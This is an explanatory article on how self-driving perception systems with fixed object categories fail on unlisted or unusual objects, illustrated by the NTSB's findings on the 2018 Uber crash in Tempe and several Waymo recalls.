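# How perception systems with fixed categories fail on objects outside those categories

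## What is a closed category scheme, and what falls outside it?

A perception system turns a machine's raw sensor readings into a description of its surroundings. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and baggage scanners all have one. Most of these systems describe the world using a fixed list of object types, which for a car might include cars, lorries, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones. Engineers call this list an ontology. The plainer term is category scheme, which covers both the list and the behaviour that the rest of the machine attaches to each type, such as that a pedestrian may step off the kerb but a cone will not. A scheme is closed when the system cannot report anything that is not on the list. A mattress on a motorway is then an out-of-ontology object, because it is a solid obstacle that matches none of the types the software can report.

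Much of the evidence on how such systems fail comes from automated driving, because crashes on public roads lead to investigations and recalls that document how the systems work. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, as in a robotaxi, while a driver-assistance system steers, brakes or warns but leaves a human responsible. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering profession's standard, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, follows this standard. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems and requires the driver of a Level 2 car, which controls speed and steering together, to stay fully engaged at all times. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment and collision warnings do none of the driving, so both fall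 outside the SAE levels. They are still driver assistance in the ordinary sense, and both depend on perception. If a Level 2 car misses the mattress, a human is supposed to be watching the road, whereas a robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat.

### From sensor to brake

The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US crash investigator, describes in unusual detail for a public document the chain from sensing to action in the Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's lidar measured distance by timing laser pulses, with a range of over 100 metres. Its radars did the same with radio waves, out to 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 metres in a wider one, and ten cameras supplied images. From these readings the software detected objects, which at this stage means only that something occupies a certain place. It tracked each object over time to get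 its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

The system then used the label to give the object a goal. For example, it generally gave an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. Path prediction combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to produce several possible trajectories. The planner compared those trajectories with the car's own intended path and changed the plan if they crossed.

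Each step in such a chain uses the previous step's output, so an error in one step affects the later ones. The system never tracks an object that the detector misses. If an object has the wrong label, the system assigns it the wrong goal and therefore predicts the wrong path, even if the lidar measured its position to the centimetre.

Newer systems separate the steps less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model whose parts are trained together and exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can hold much more information than a label. The model still outputs explicit objects with semantic attributes, along with forecasts of what other road users will do and candidate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories before the car follows them, and Waymo keeps the explicit objects partly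 because they make this checking possible. Embeddings could in principle give the planner information about something that fits no label, but Waymo gives no figures on how often they do.

### Why the classifier always has an answer

A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of its known categories. The usual design, which van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, lay out stage by stage, is a neural network that first reduces the image to a set of numerical features and then computes from them one score per category. These raw scores are called logits. A last operation, softmax, converts them into percentages:

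$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for category $i$, and the sum runs over every category on the list. The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to one. The category with the largest share becomes the label.

Take a scheme with three categories and two different images:

| | Car | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
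| First image, scores | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exponentials | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| Softmax | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Second image, scores | −3.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Exponentials | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Softmax | 63% | 23% | 14% |

Every score for the second image is 5 lower than for the first, which multiplies all three exponentials by $e^{-5}$. That factor cancels in the division, so the output for both images is 63% car, even though the first matches "car" fairly well and the second matches none of the three categories, with "car" only the least bad option.

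Softmax training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so a score of −3 doesn't always mean a poor match. In practice, though, the level does carry information. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that unfamiliar images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude than familiar ones, and *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) points out that softmax normalises much of that magnitude away. Softmax therefore discards most of the network's evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

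Dividing by the total also assumes that the true answer is on the list. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes, for radio signals, that making the shares add up to one is reasonable only if the listed classes are collectively exhaustive. When the true answer is not on the list, 63% car means only that the thing looks more like a car than like a pedestrian or a bicycle. *Managing the unknown in machine learning* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) describes the features as a space that the classifier divides entirely among its known categories, including the regions where it had no training examples, so an unknown object always falls in a region assigned to one of them.

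A network's confidence can even rise as its input becomes less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for ReLU networks, a very common type, this happens under a mild condition. As an input moves ever further from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence in one category approaches 100%. Far enough out, the network behaves as a single linear function, so the gaps between its category scores grow steadily, and softmax converts a large gap into near certainty. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded. They also show that a different design, the radial basis function network, assigns nearly equal confidence to every category in the same situation, so not all classifiers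 are overconfident in this way.

### When the detector reports nothing

In street scenes, an object detector usually proposes boxes around parts of the image and scores each box against the list of categories. It can therefore fail in a second way, by proposing no box around an unlisted object.

Detectors miss unlisted objects largely because of how they are trained. People draw boxes around the listed objects in many photographs, and training rewards the detector for reproducing those boxes and penalises it for proposing others. If a photograph contains a giraffe and the list does not, the giraffe counts as background, and each pass through the data pushes its score down. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) tested this explanation. A standard detector trained on 20 categories found 10.9% of the objects in other categories (measured by average recall, which averages over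 looser and stricter standards for a matching box). Recall rose to 18.0% when the only change was to take the "background" examples mostly from inside the labelled boxes, where unlabelled objects are rarer. Pasting the labelled objects onto enlarged patches of background, which left almost no unlabelled objects in the picture, raised it to 30.8%. Neither change taught the detector a new category, so much of the original shortfall came from training it to treat unlisted objects as background.

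More recent architectures do this too. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, describe a widely used transformer-based detector that pairs each labelled object with one of its candidate slots during training and treats every unpaired slot as background. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes detectors for traffic scenes as still limited to the categories they were trained on.

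A second filter operates on the road, where detectors discard any box whose score falls below a threshold. Developers typically choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the listed categories. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested a detector trained on driving images on a standard collection of photographs of other things. It produced no output on 59% of the images in one set. Those photographs look unlike driving footage, so the 59% figure shouldn't be taken as a rate for real roads. The more telling result is that the usual benchmark scores ignored the images with no detections.

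Whether an unlisted object gets a wrong label or no label depends a good deal on how closely it resembles a listed category. Montoya and colleagues found that objects similar to a listed category are easier to locate and easier to mistake for it, while dissimilar ones more often go unreported. The 20-category detector in the giraffe experiment, which had categories for cats, dogs and horses, found 78.6% of bears and 1.2% of skis. So a detector like this may well label a deer on the road as a dog and miss a fallen ladder.

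### Four ways to miss an object

To say that a car "failed to see" something can therefore mean several different things, and they call for different repairs.

The object, like the mattress, may not belong to any listed category. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) gives lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as typical cases.

An object can also belong to a listed category but appear in an unusual form or place. For example, a lorry may be lying on its side across two lanes, when nearly all the lorries in the training images stood upright. Shoeb and colleagues distinguish such anomalies from unknown categories because a model may still label them correctly. More varied training examples could help with these anomalies, but adding categories to the list would not.

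In other cases the sensors pick up a listed object and the software drops it. Suppose a detector gives a cyclist at dusk a score of 0.3 for "cyclist" and the threshold is 0.5. The list includes cyclists and the detector's best guess is right, but the detection never reaches the planner. Lowering the threshold brings more false alarms, which are reports of a hazard where none exists, and these cause needless braking.

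Finally, the sensors may never register the object: a child behind a parked van, say. No change to the categories touches that case.

The borders between the four are not always clear. A person pushing a bicycle, like the pedestrian in Tempe, could count as an unlisted category or as an unusual pedestrian, depending on how people labelled such cases in the training images. One crash can also involve more than one of the four. This division is still the best way to sort the crash cases below, because a company that responds to a filtering failure by adding a category changes a part that was working and leaves the filtering unfixed.

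Researchers use two names for work on this problem, and neither covers all of it. Open-set recognition means classifying the known categories correctly while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not a new category is the reason. The difference could be a semantic shift (new kinds of thing) or a covariate shift (the same kinds of thing looking different, in snow or through another camera). Van den Bergh and colleagues distinguish the two tasks this way and treat OOD detection as the broader one. Usage varies, however. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that for classification both fields address the same problem, semantic shift, and differ mainly in their testing conventions, whether they allow extra training data, and the range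 of tasks they cover.

A pedestrian in heavy snow may look unlike anything in the training data, but a vehicle's perception system should still output "pedestrian". A system that flagged every such input as unknown would be of little use in winter. Most OOD methods for detectors also score boxes that the detector has already produced. Montoya and colleagues point out that these methods have nothing to score where there is no box, so they cannot recover an object that the detector filtered out or the sensors never registered.

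### Why an "other" label is not enough

Various methods open a classifier to objects outside its list by adding an "other" or "unknown" category. Whether this also opens the whole scheme depends on how later steps use the label, because path prediction and planning rely on the behaviour attached to each category, and "other" has no natural behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a deer and a construction barrier, both missing from a car's list. The car should wait for the deer, which may move, and steer round the barrier, which will not. Because the planner cannot distinguish the deer from the barrier using a single "unknown" label, Zhang and colleagues propose coarser labels such as "unknown animal".

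Developers have to choose a default for objects that fit no specific category, and that default is in effect a guess about what unknown things are like. Uber's engineers included an "other" category. According to the NTSB, the software assigned no goal to objects in that category, treated them as stationary, and considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

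## Why did the Uber test car in Tempe not brake for a pedestrian it had detected?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a test route it had already completed once that evening, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. Herzberg was crossing mid-block, about 115 metres from the next crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting.

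The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. No sensor reported a fault. The investigators' final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs from Uber's data what the software did with that detection:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
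|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
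| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None (operator takes the wheel) | None |

The radar first labeled Herzberg "vehicle", and the lidar supplied every later label, starting with "other". The text of the NTSB's vehicle automation report gives "other" as the first label overall, but the table in the same document and the final report both give "vehicle". The car began slowing 1.5 seconds before impact because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

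At no point did the label read "pedestrian". Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction also kept her out of the car's way.

### How a walking person became a stationary object

Three design rules determined what path the software predicted when an object's goal or its tracking history was missing.

When the classifier changed an object's label, path prediction stopped using the positions recorded under the old label and treated the object as new. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it did not account for someone crossing in the middle of a block.

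The software changed Herzberg's label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. The sensors had been tracking her for three seconds by then, and she had walked out of the left-turn lanes into the through lane next to the car's. When the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, leaving only one, which was not enough to calculate speed or direction. It therefore predicted that the bicycle would stay still in the neighbouring lane. A tenth of a second later the label was still "bicycle", so the software could apply the goal for a bicycle in a traffic lane, which was to ride along it. The predicted path now ran parallel to the car's. Neither prediction had her continuing sideways into the car's lane, although the discarded positions showed her moving in that direction.

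The NTSB does not explain why Uber discarded the history. Uber may have done so because a changed label can mean that the tracker has confused two neighbouring objects, in which case the old positions belong to a different object.

Lost history can't account for the whole failure, though. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second to build up a new history, and a walking person covers more than a metre in that time. The NTSB's table lists every change of predicted path and has none in that interval. The goal attached to "bicycle" seems to have outweighed the sideways movement. This is an inference, since the NTSB notes that path prediction drew on many factors beyond those in its table, but if it is right, a steady wrong label would have been almost as dangerous as a changing one. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements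 of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which uses the Tempe crash as a motivating case, proposes testing perception systems against formal rules, for example that an object must have its proper class in at least four frames out of five. The rule needs to specify the proper class because a test for consistency alone would have passed the second in which the software steadily labelled Herzberg a bicycle.

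Of the system's rules, later accounts most often misstate the one about crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an account in which Uber had not programmed the system to classify a jaywalker. The NTSB's final report describes a narrower limitation, which is that the system could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. It could identify pedestrians, and away from a crosswalk it could even predict a mid-block crossing from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB is partly responsible for the confusion, because one sentence of its report attributes both the wrong label and the wrong predicted path to the missing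 crosswalk.

The system never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, so the crosswalk rule never applied to her, and the other two rules caused the failure. Even if the classifier had identified her correctly in some frames, each change of label would still have erased the observed speed needed to predict that she would cross. The NTSB says little about why the classifier never identified her correctly, beyond noting that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

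Other trackers, like Uber's, have tied an object's history to its label. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) describes trackers that link detections between frames only within a category, so a single wrong label can interrupt the track. It proposes linking detections regardless of label, then giving the whole track its most frequent label. *Open3DTrack* (2024) modifies a 3D tracker that relied on facts about each category, such as its maximum speed, and failed on objects with new labels or none. The modified version tracks objects by position, size, heading and velocity instead.

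Either method would probably have kept Herzberg's path intact. The vote over labels would not have corrected the label, because the only options were vehicle, bicycle and other. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2019) wanted a larger design change, in which cars would extrapolate an object's movement without relying on classification.

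### The second in which the car held back

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again classified Herzberg as "other". It placed her partly in the car's lane and predicted that she was not moving, so the planner plotted a path around her on the right. That path would have avoided a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, so it led towards the side of the lane that she was about to enter.

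Three tenths of a second later, the software labelled her a "bicycle" and predicted that her path would lie fully in the car's lane. By then the car could no longer steer round her. The software now classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. A low jerk limit makes driving smoother, but the brakes take longer to reach full strength.

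When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, a period Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it used the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the preceding eighteen months, so abrupt braking was a reasonable concern, although the NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking had led to any of those collisions.

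The system did not warn the operator when the one-second braking delay began. IEEE Spectrum reported that an alert sounded then, but according to the NTSB's final report, it sounded only when the delay ended.

If braking within the two limits would still prevent the collision, the car would then brake up to those limits. If not, it would sound the alert and begin to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. By Uber's definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and another second at nearly full speed could only increase the amount needed. The car would therefore almost always slow only gradually, unless the alarm was false or the obstacle moved away.

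In Tempe, the suppression of braking ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded and the software started its plan to slow the car gently, possibly too late for the brakes to respond. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB accepted that a pause of this kind may be technically reasonable in a system still in development, where errors are expected. It criticized the combination of the pause with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, and found that this combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

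### When braking had to begin

Neither NTSB document works out how much distance the car needed to stop within Uber's own limits. The limits are enough to calculate it, however, and the estimates below are such a calculation and not the NTSB's. They start from 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, and assume that the brakes respond at once. If braking reached 7 m/s² instantly, the stopping distance would be

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 \text{ m}$$

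The limit of 5 m/s³ rules that out. Braking needs 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength, and in that time the car travels about 26 metres and slows only to 15.2 m/s. Stopping from there takes another 16.5 metres or so, which makes roughly 42 metres in all. A car at 45 mph covers 42 metres in about 2.1 seconds. (The NTSB also has a figure of 2.1 seconds, but for a different quantity: the time the car would take to come to rest from 44 mph under the hardest braking that the road surface allowed.)

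To stop short of Herzberg within its permitted limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, but it did not identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before. At 2.1 seconds, the software labelled her a "bicycle" and predicted that she would continue along the next lane, clear of the car. In the previous three and a half seconds, it had changed her label from "vehicle" to "other" and back, alternated between the two several more times, and then switched to "bicycle". The sensors had detected her early enough for an ordinary stop, but the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way until too little time was left for one.

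The car also didn't need to stop completely, since slowing down gives a pedestrian more time to cross. The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

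After the crash, Volvo simulated how the factory system would have responded to 20 variations on Herzberg's movement. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no help from the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 of the variations for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom ran a physical test on a closed course, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

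*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on governing conflicting goals in automated vehicles, argues that Uber's car could have slowed down while its classification remained unresolved. With no other cars around, this would probably have been safe and would quite likely have saved Herzberg's life. If the car had begun braking at a mild 2 m/s² when the label started alternating, 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of collision about three quarters of a second later, travelling at about 25 mph instead of 39. It is uncertain whether she would have been clear by then, but a collision at 25 mph is much easier to survive. The drawback is that the car would slow for every alternating label, including the many that belong to nothing dangerous.

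### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December with different software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber had shortened action suppression in stages before removing it. The car would brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe, and the limit on how quickly braking could increase rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and moved its own radars to another frequency.

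The change to the build-up limit made a large difference in the last second. By the same kind of estimate as before, if the old software had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact without any suppression, the car would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph, because braking would barely have reached full strength. If the software had also had the new limit, the speed at impact would have been in the low 20s.

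At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to Uber, this version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber said it would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. The distances alone make this plausible, since 88 metres is about twice what the car needed to stop even under the old limits.

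The simulation is weaker evidence about which change mattered. Uber ran it on its own software, and the NTSB's vehicle automation report notes that the September version contained other changes it does not describe. Neither keeping an object's history nor allowing for jaywalking would by itself make a classifier recognise a pedestrian, so the early correct label must have come from some of these other changes or from the new way of combining sensor data. A more informative test would have run the new path prediction on the old classifier's changing labels. Timely braking in that test would have shown that the car could be safe without labelling the pedestrian correctly. The NTSB does not mention any such test.

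Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the car in Tempe had been traveling at 45 mph. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Uber could have done without the suppression at the speeds it was introduced for.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It said she failed to do so because her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last look down began about 6 seconds before the impact and ended about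 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB listed Uber's failures as contributing causes: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of the operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team but no standalone operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The final report also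 listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

The courts dealt only with the operator. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLive, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

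The category scheme was one of several causes of Herzberg's death. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on other safeguards to catch the software's mistakes. But it had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, restricted its own, and left a single person to watch the road. Any one of these safeguards, if it had worked, might have prevented the death despite the wrong labels.

Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers, but its software had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The operators' training also included jaywalkers, simulated by motorised dummies on a closed course.

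### Was a person pushing a bicycle outside the category scheme?

Uber's list of categories contained both "pedestrian" and "bicyclist". Herzberg was on foot, so she was a pedestrian in the ordinary sense, but she was walking beside a bicycle, which changed her outline.

A person pushing a bicycle was arguably an out-of-ontology object. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, published before the investigators' findings, reported that most experts suspected misclassification, because someone pushing a bicycle with bags produces an unfamiliar point cloud, the set of points in space that a lidar returns. The repeated "other" labels fit that explanation. Lidar systems still have difficulty telling people from bicycles. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested roadside sensors with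 a classifier that correctly identified 47 of 48 road users over most of their tracks. The one it got wrong was a cyclist who rode straight at the sensor and so looked as narrow as a pedestrian.

The evidence better supports treating her as an unusual member of a listed category, though. Uber's later software labelled her a pedestrian, and the changes the NTSB describes include a new goal for pedestrians but no new category for people with bicycles. The Thatcham test also supports this view, because a production car of the same model responded to a dummy pushing a bicycle.

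Uber's system had a category for pedestrians, but the behaviour Uber had attached to it did not include jaywalking. Even if the system had labelled Herzberg correctly, the category's explicit goals would not have covered what she was doing, and the software would have had to work out her path from her speed alone.

Adding "person pushing a bicycle" to the list might have helped if the classifier had recognised the new type reliably. It could also have made matters worse under the old rule, which erased an object's history whenever its label changed, because the classifier would have had one more label to switch to. Keeping the history would have helped whatever the label, and so would a different default for unknown objects. Of the three labels the software gave Herzberg, "other" was arguably the most accurate, since she was neither a vehicle nor a bicycle, but it was the one that made the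 software treat her as stationary.

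## Why have robotaxis hit objects and people that their sensors registered?

In Tempe, the sensors detected a pedestrian, but the software predicted the wrong path for her. Four later cases, three involving Waymo and one involving its competitor Cruise, help show how common that kind of failure is in driverless cars. Much of the public evidence comes from recall filings, in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo owns all its cars and, in its three cases, had installed the update before it filed the recall.

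### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, where it should not have been, and the pickup stuck out into the lane on its right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

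Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The error could occur when a towed vehicle's rearmost wheels were turned well to one side, which kept the vehicle at an angle instead of in line behind the tow truck. When a pickup faces backwards, its rearmost wheels are its front wheels, which steer.

Most vehicles travel in the direction they point, and most trailers follow whatever is pulling them, but the pickup did neither. Software designed for either behaviour would have predicted that the pickup would move left into the tow truck's lane, leaving the Waymo car's lane clear. This explanation is a guess, because Waymo does not give the path its software predicted. But if the software was predicting the pickup's motion, it must have detected the pickup.

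In the opening section's four-way division, the pickup belonged to a listed category but was in an unusual arrangement. Uber's software in Tempe mislabelled a pedestrian. The label "vehicle" would have been correct for the pickup, but it could still have led to the wrong prediction because of how vehicles usually behave.

Waymo called such a configuration "exceptionally rare" and both collisions minor. No one was hurt. Waymo reported to NHTSA that its cars were traveling at 35 mph (*Report 30270-7013*) and 23 mph (*Report 30270-6878*), but the pickup was moving in the same direction, so the difference in speed was much smaller. Waymo began installing the new software nine days after the collisions. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before deciding to recall 444 vehicles.

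The claim that Waymo cars rarely meet a load like this one is plausible, but the second collision raises the concern that their software often fails when they do. According to the crash reports, the two collisions happened only two minutes apart. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas a second human driver would probably have steered round the pickup. Waymo has not published how many of its cars, if any, passed the tow truck safely.

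The following May, someone in Phoenix filmed a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while it followed a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) listed the video among the incidents that Waymo had to explain. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how the system accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as things on a trailer. We can't tell from the video alone whether the tree caused the swerving. If it did, the December update had fixed only a narrow case and left a related problem in place.

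### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car and hurt no one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash:

- The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
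- The perception system had given the object a low damage score.
- The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo does not define "damage score", but it appears to estimate how much harm the car would cause or suffer by hitting the object. A robotaxi needs some such estimate so that it does not brake hard for every plastic bag. The perception system must have registered the pole to score it, and the error was in judging how solid or dangerous the pole was.

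Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how a low damage score for a utility pole could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. He suspected that the software had correctly identified the pole, but that somebody had marked the whole category as acceptable to hit. If so, every utility pole had the wrong score. Alternatively, the system may estimate a separate score for each object using sensor data, and its estimate for this pole may have been too low. Waymo's description fits both explanations.

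The other three conditions partly answer Koopman's question. On most streets a kerb separates the poles from the traffic. If the map includes that edge, the car stays clear of the poles regardless of their scores, and a parked car or a bin beside a pole would have the same effect. Test cars could therefore have passed thousands of wrongly scored poles without touching one. In the alley, the drivable surface ran up to the pole, and pulling over took the car towards it. None of this explains why nobody found the error by checking the scores, which Waymo could have done for all the poles its cars had already passed.

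Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles. A software update improved the response to poles and similar objects, and a map update added hard edges around them. Every car had both updates within 16 days of the crash. The map update helps only with poles that are on the map, so a car would have to rely on the software update to avoid a pole put up later.

This case most resembles the one in the opening section, where the software discarded its detection of a cyclist at dusk because its confidence was too low. With the pole, though, the software may have detected an object with high confidence and still not classified it as something to avoid.

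### Chains and gates

A week before the pole crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo. In its *ODI Resume* (2024), a summary published at the time, NHTSA counted 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and mentioned collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In its letters to the company, NHTSA said that several of the objects were clearly visible and that a competent driver would be expected to avoid them.

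A year later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) acknowledged 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA had cited seven of them, and Waymo disclosed the other nine. No one was injured. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barrier "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". Taken literally, both explanations mean that the system detected something, but the first could also cover a chain that appeared in the data as a few scattered points, which the software discarded as noise, or one that it detected only at the last moment.

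Chains are hard to detect at a distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.1° apart, the gap between them is about 3.5 centimetres at 20 metres, wide enough to miss a thin chain, but only 3.5 millimetres at 2 metres. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6838* describes a Waymo car touching a hanging chain in a Tempe parking lot at 2 mph, and NHTSA's *Report 30270-7729* describes a similar contact in Santa Monica at 4 mph. A car moving at 4 mph takes more than a second to cover its last 2 metres and can stop in about a quarter of a metre once it brakes hard, so there was probably time for the sensors to detect the chain and for the car to stop. This suggests that the software received some trace of the chain and did not treat it as an obstacle, though a chain close to the bumper may also be outside a sensor's field of view.

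Collisions with gates can have a different cause, because a car could detect a gate perfectly and still misjudge how soon it would close. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7058* describes a car that tried to enter an apartment complex in Scottsdale while an automatic gate was closing. The gate touched the rear corner of the car. Waymo does not identify the 16 collisions individually, and a single recall may well cover several different faults. The software may have dropped some of the chains, the sensors may never have registered others, and "chain" may not have been on Waymo's list of categories at all.

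Waymo says it had identified these barriers as a weakness before the investigation began. It released a software fix on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figures.

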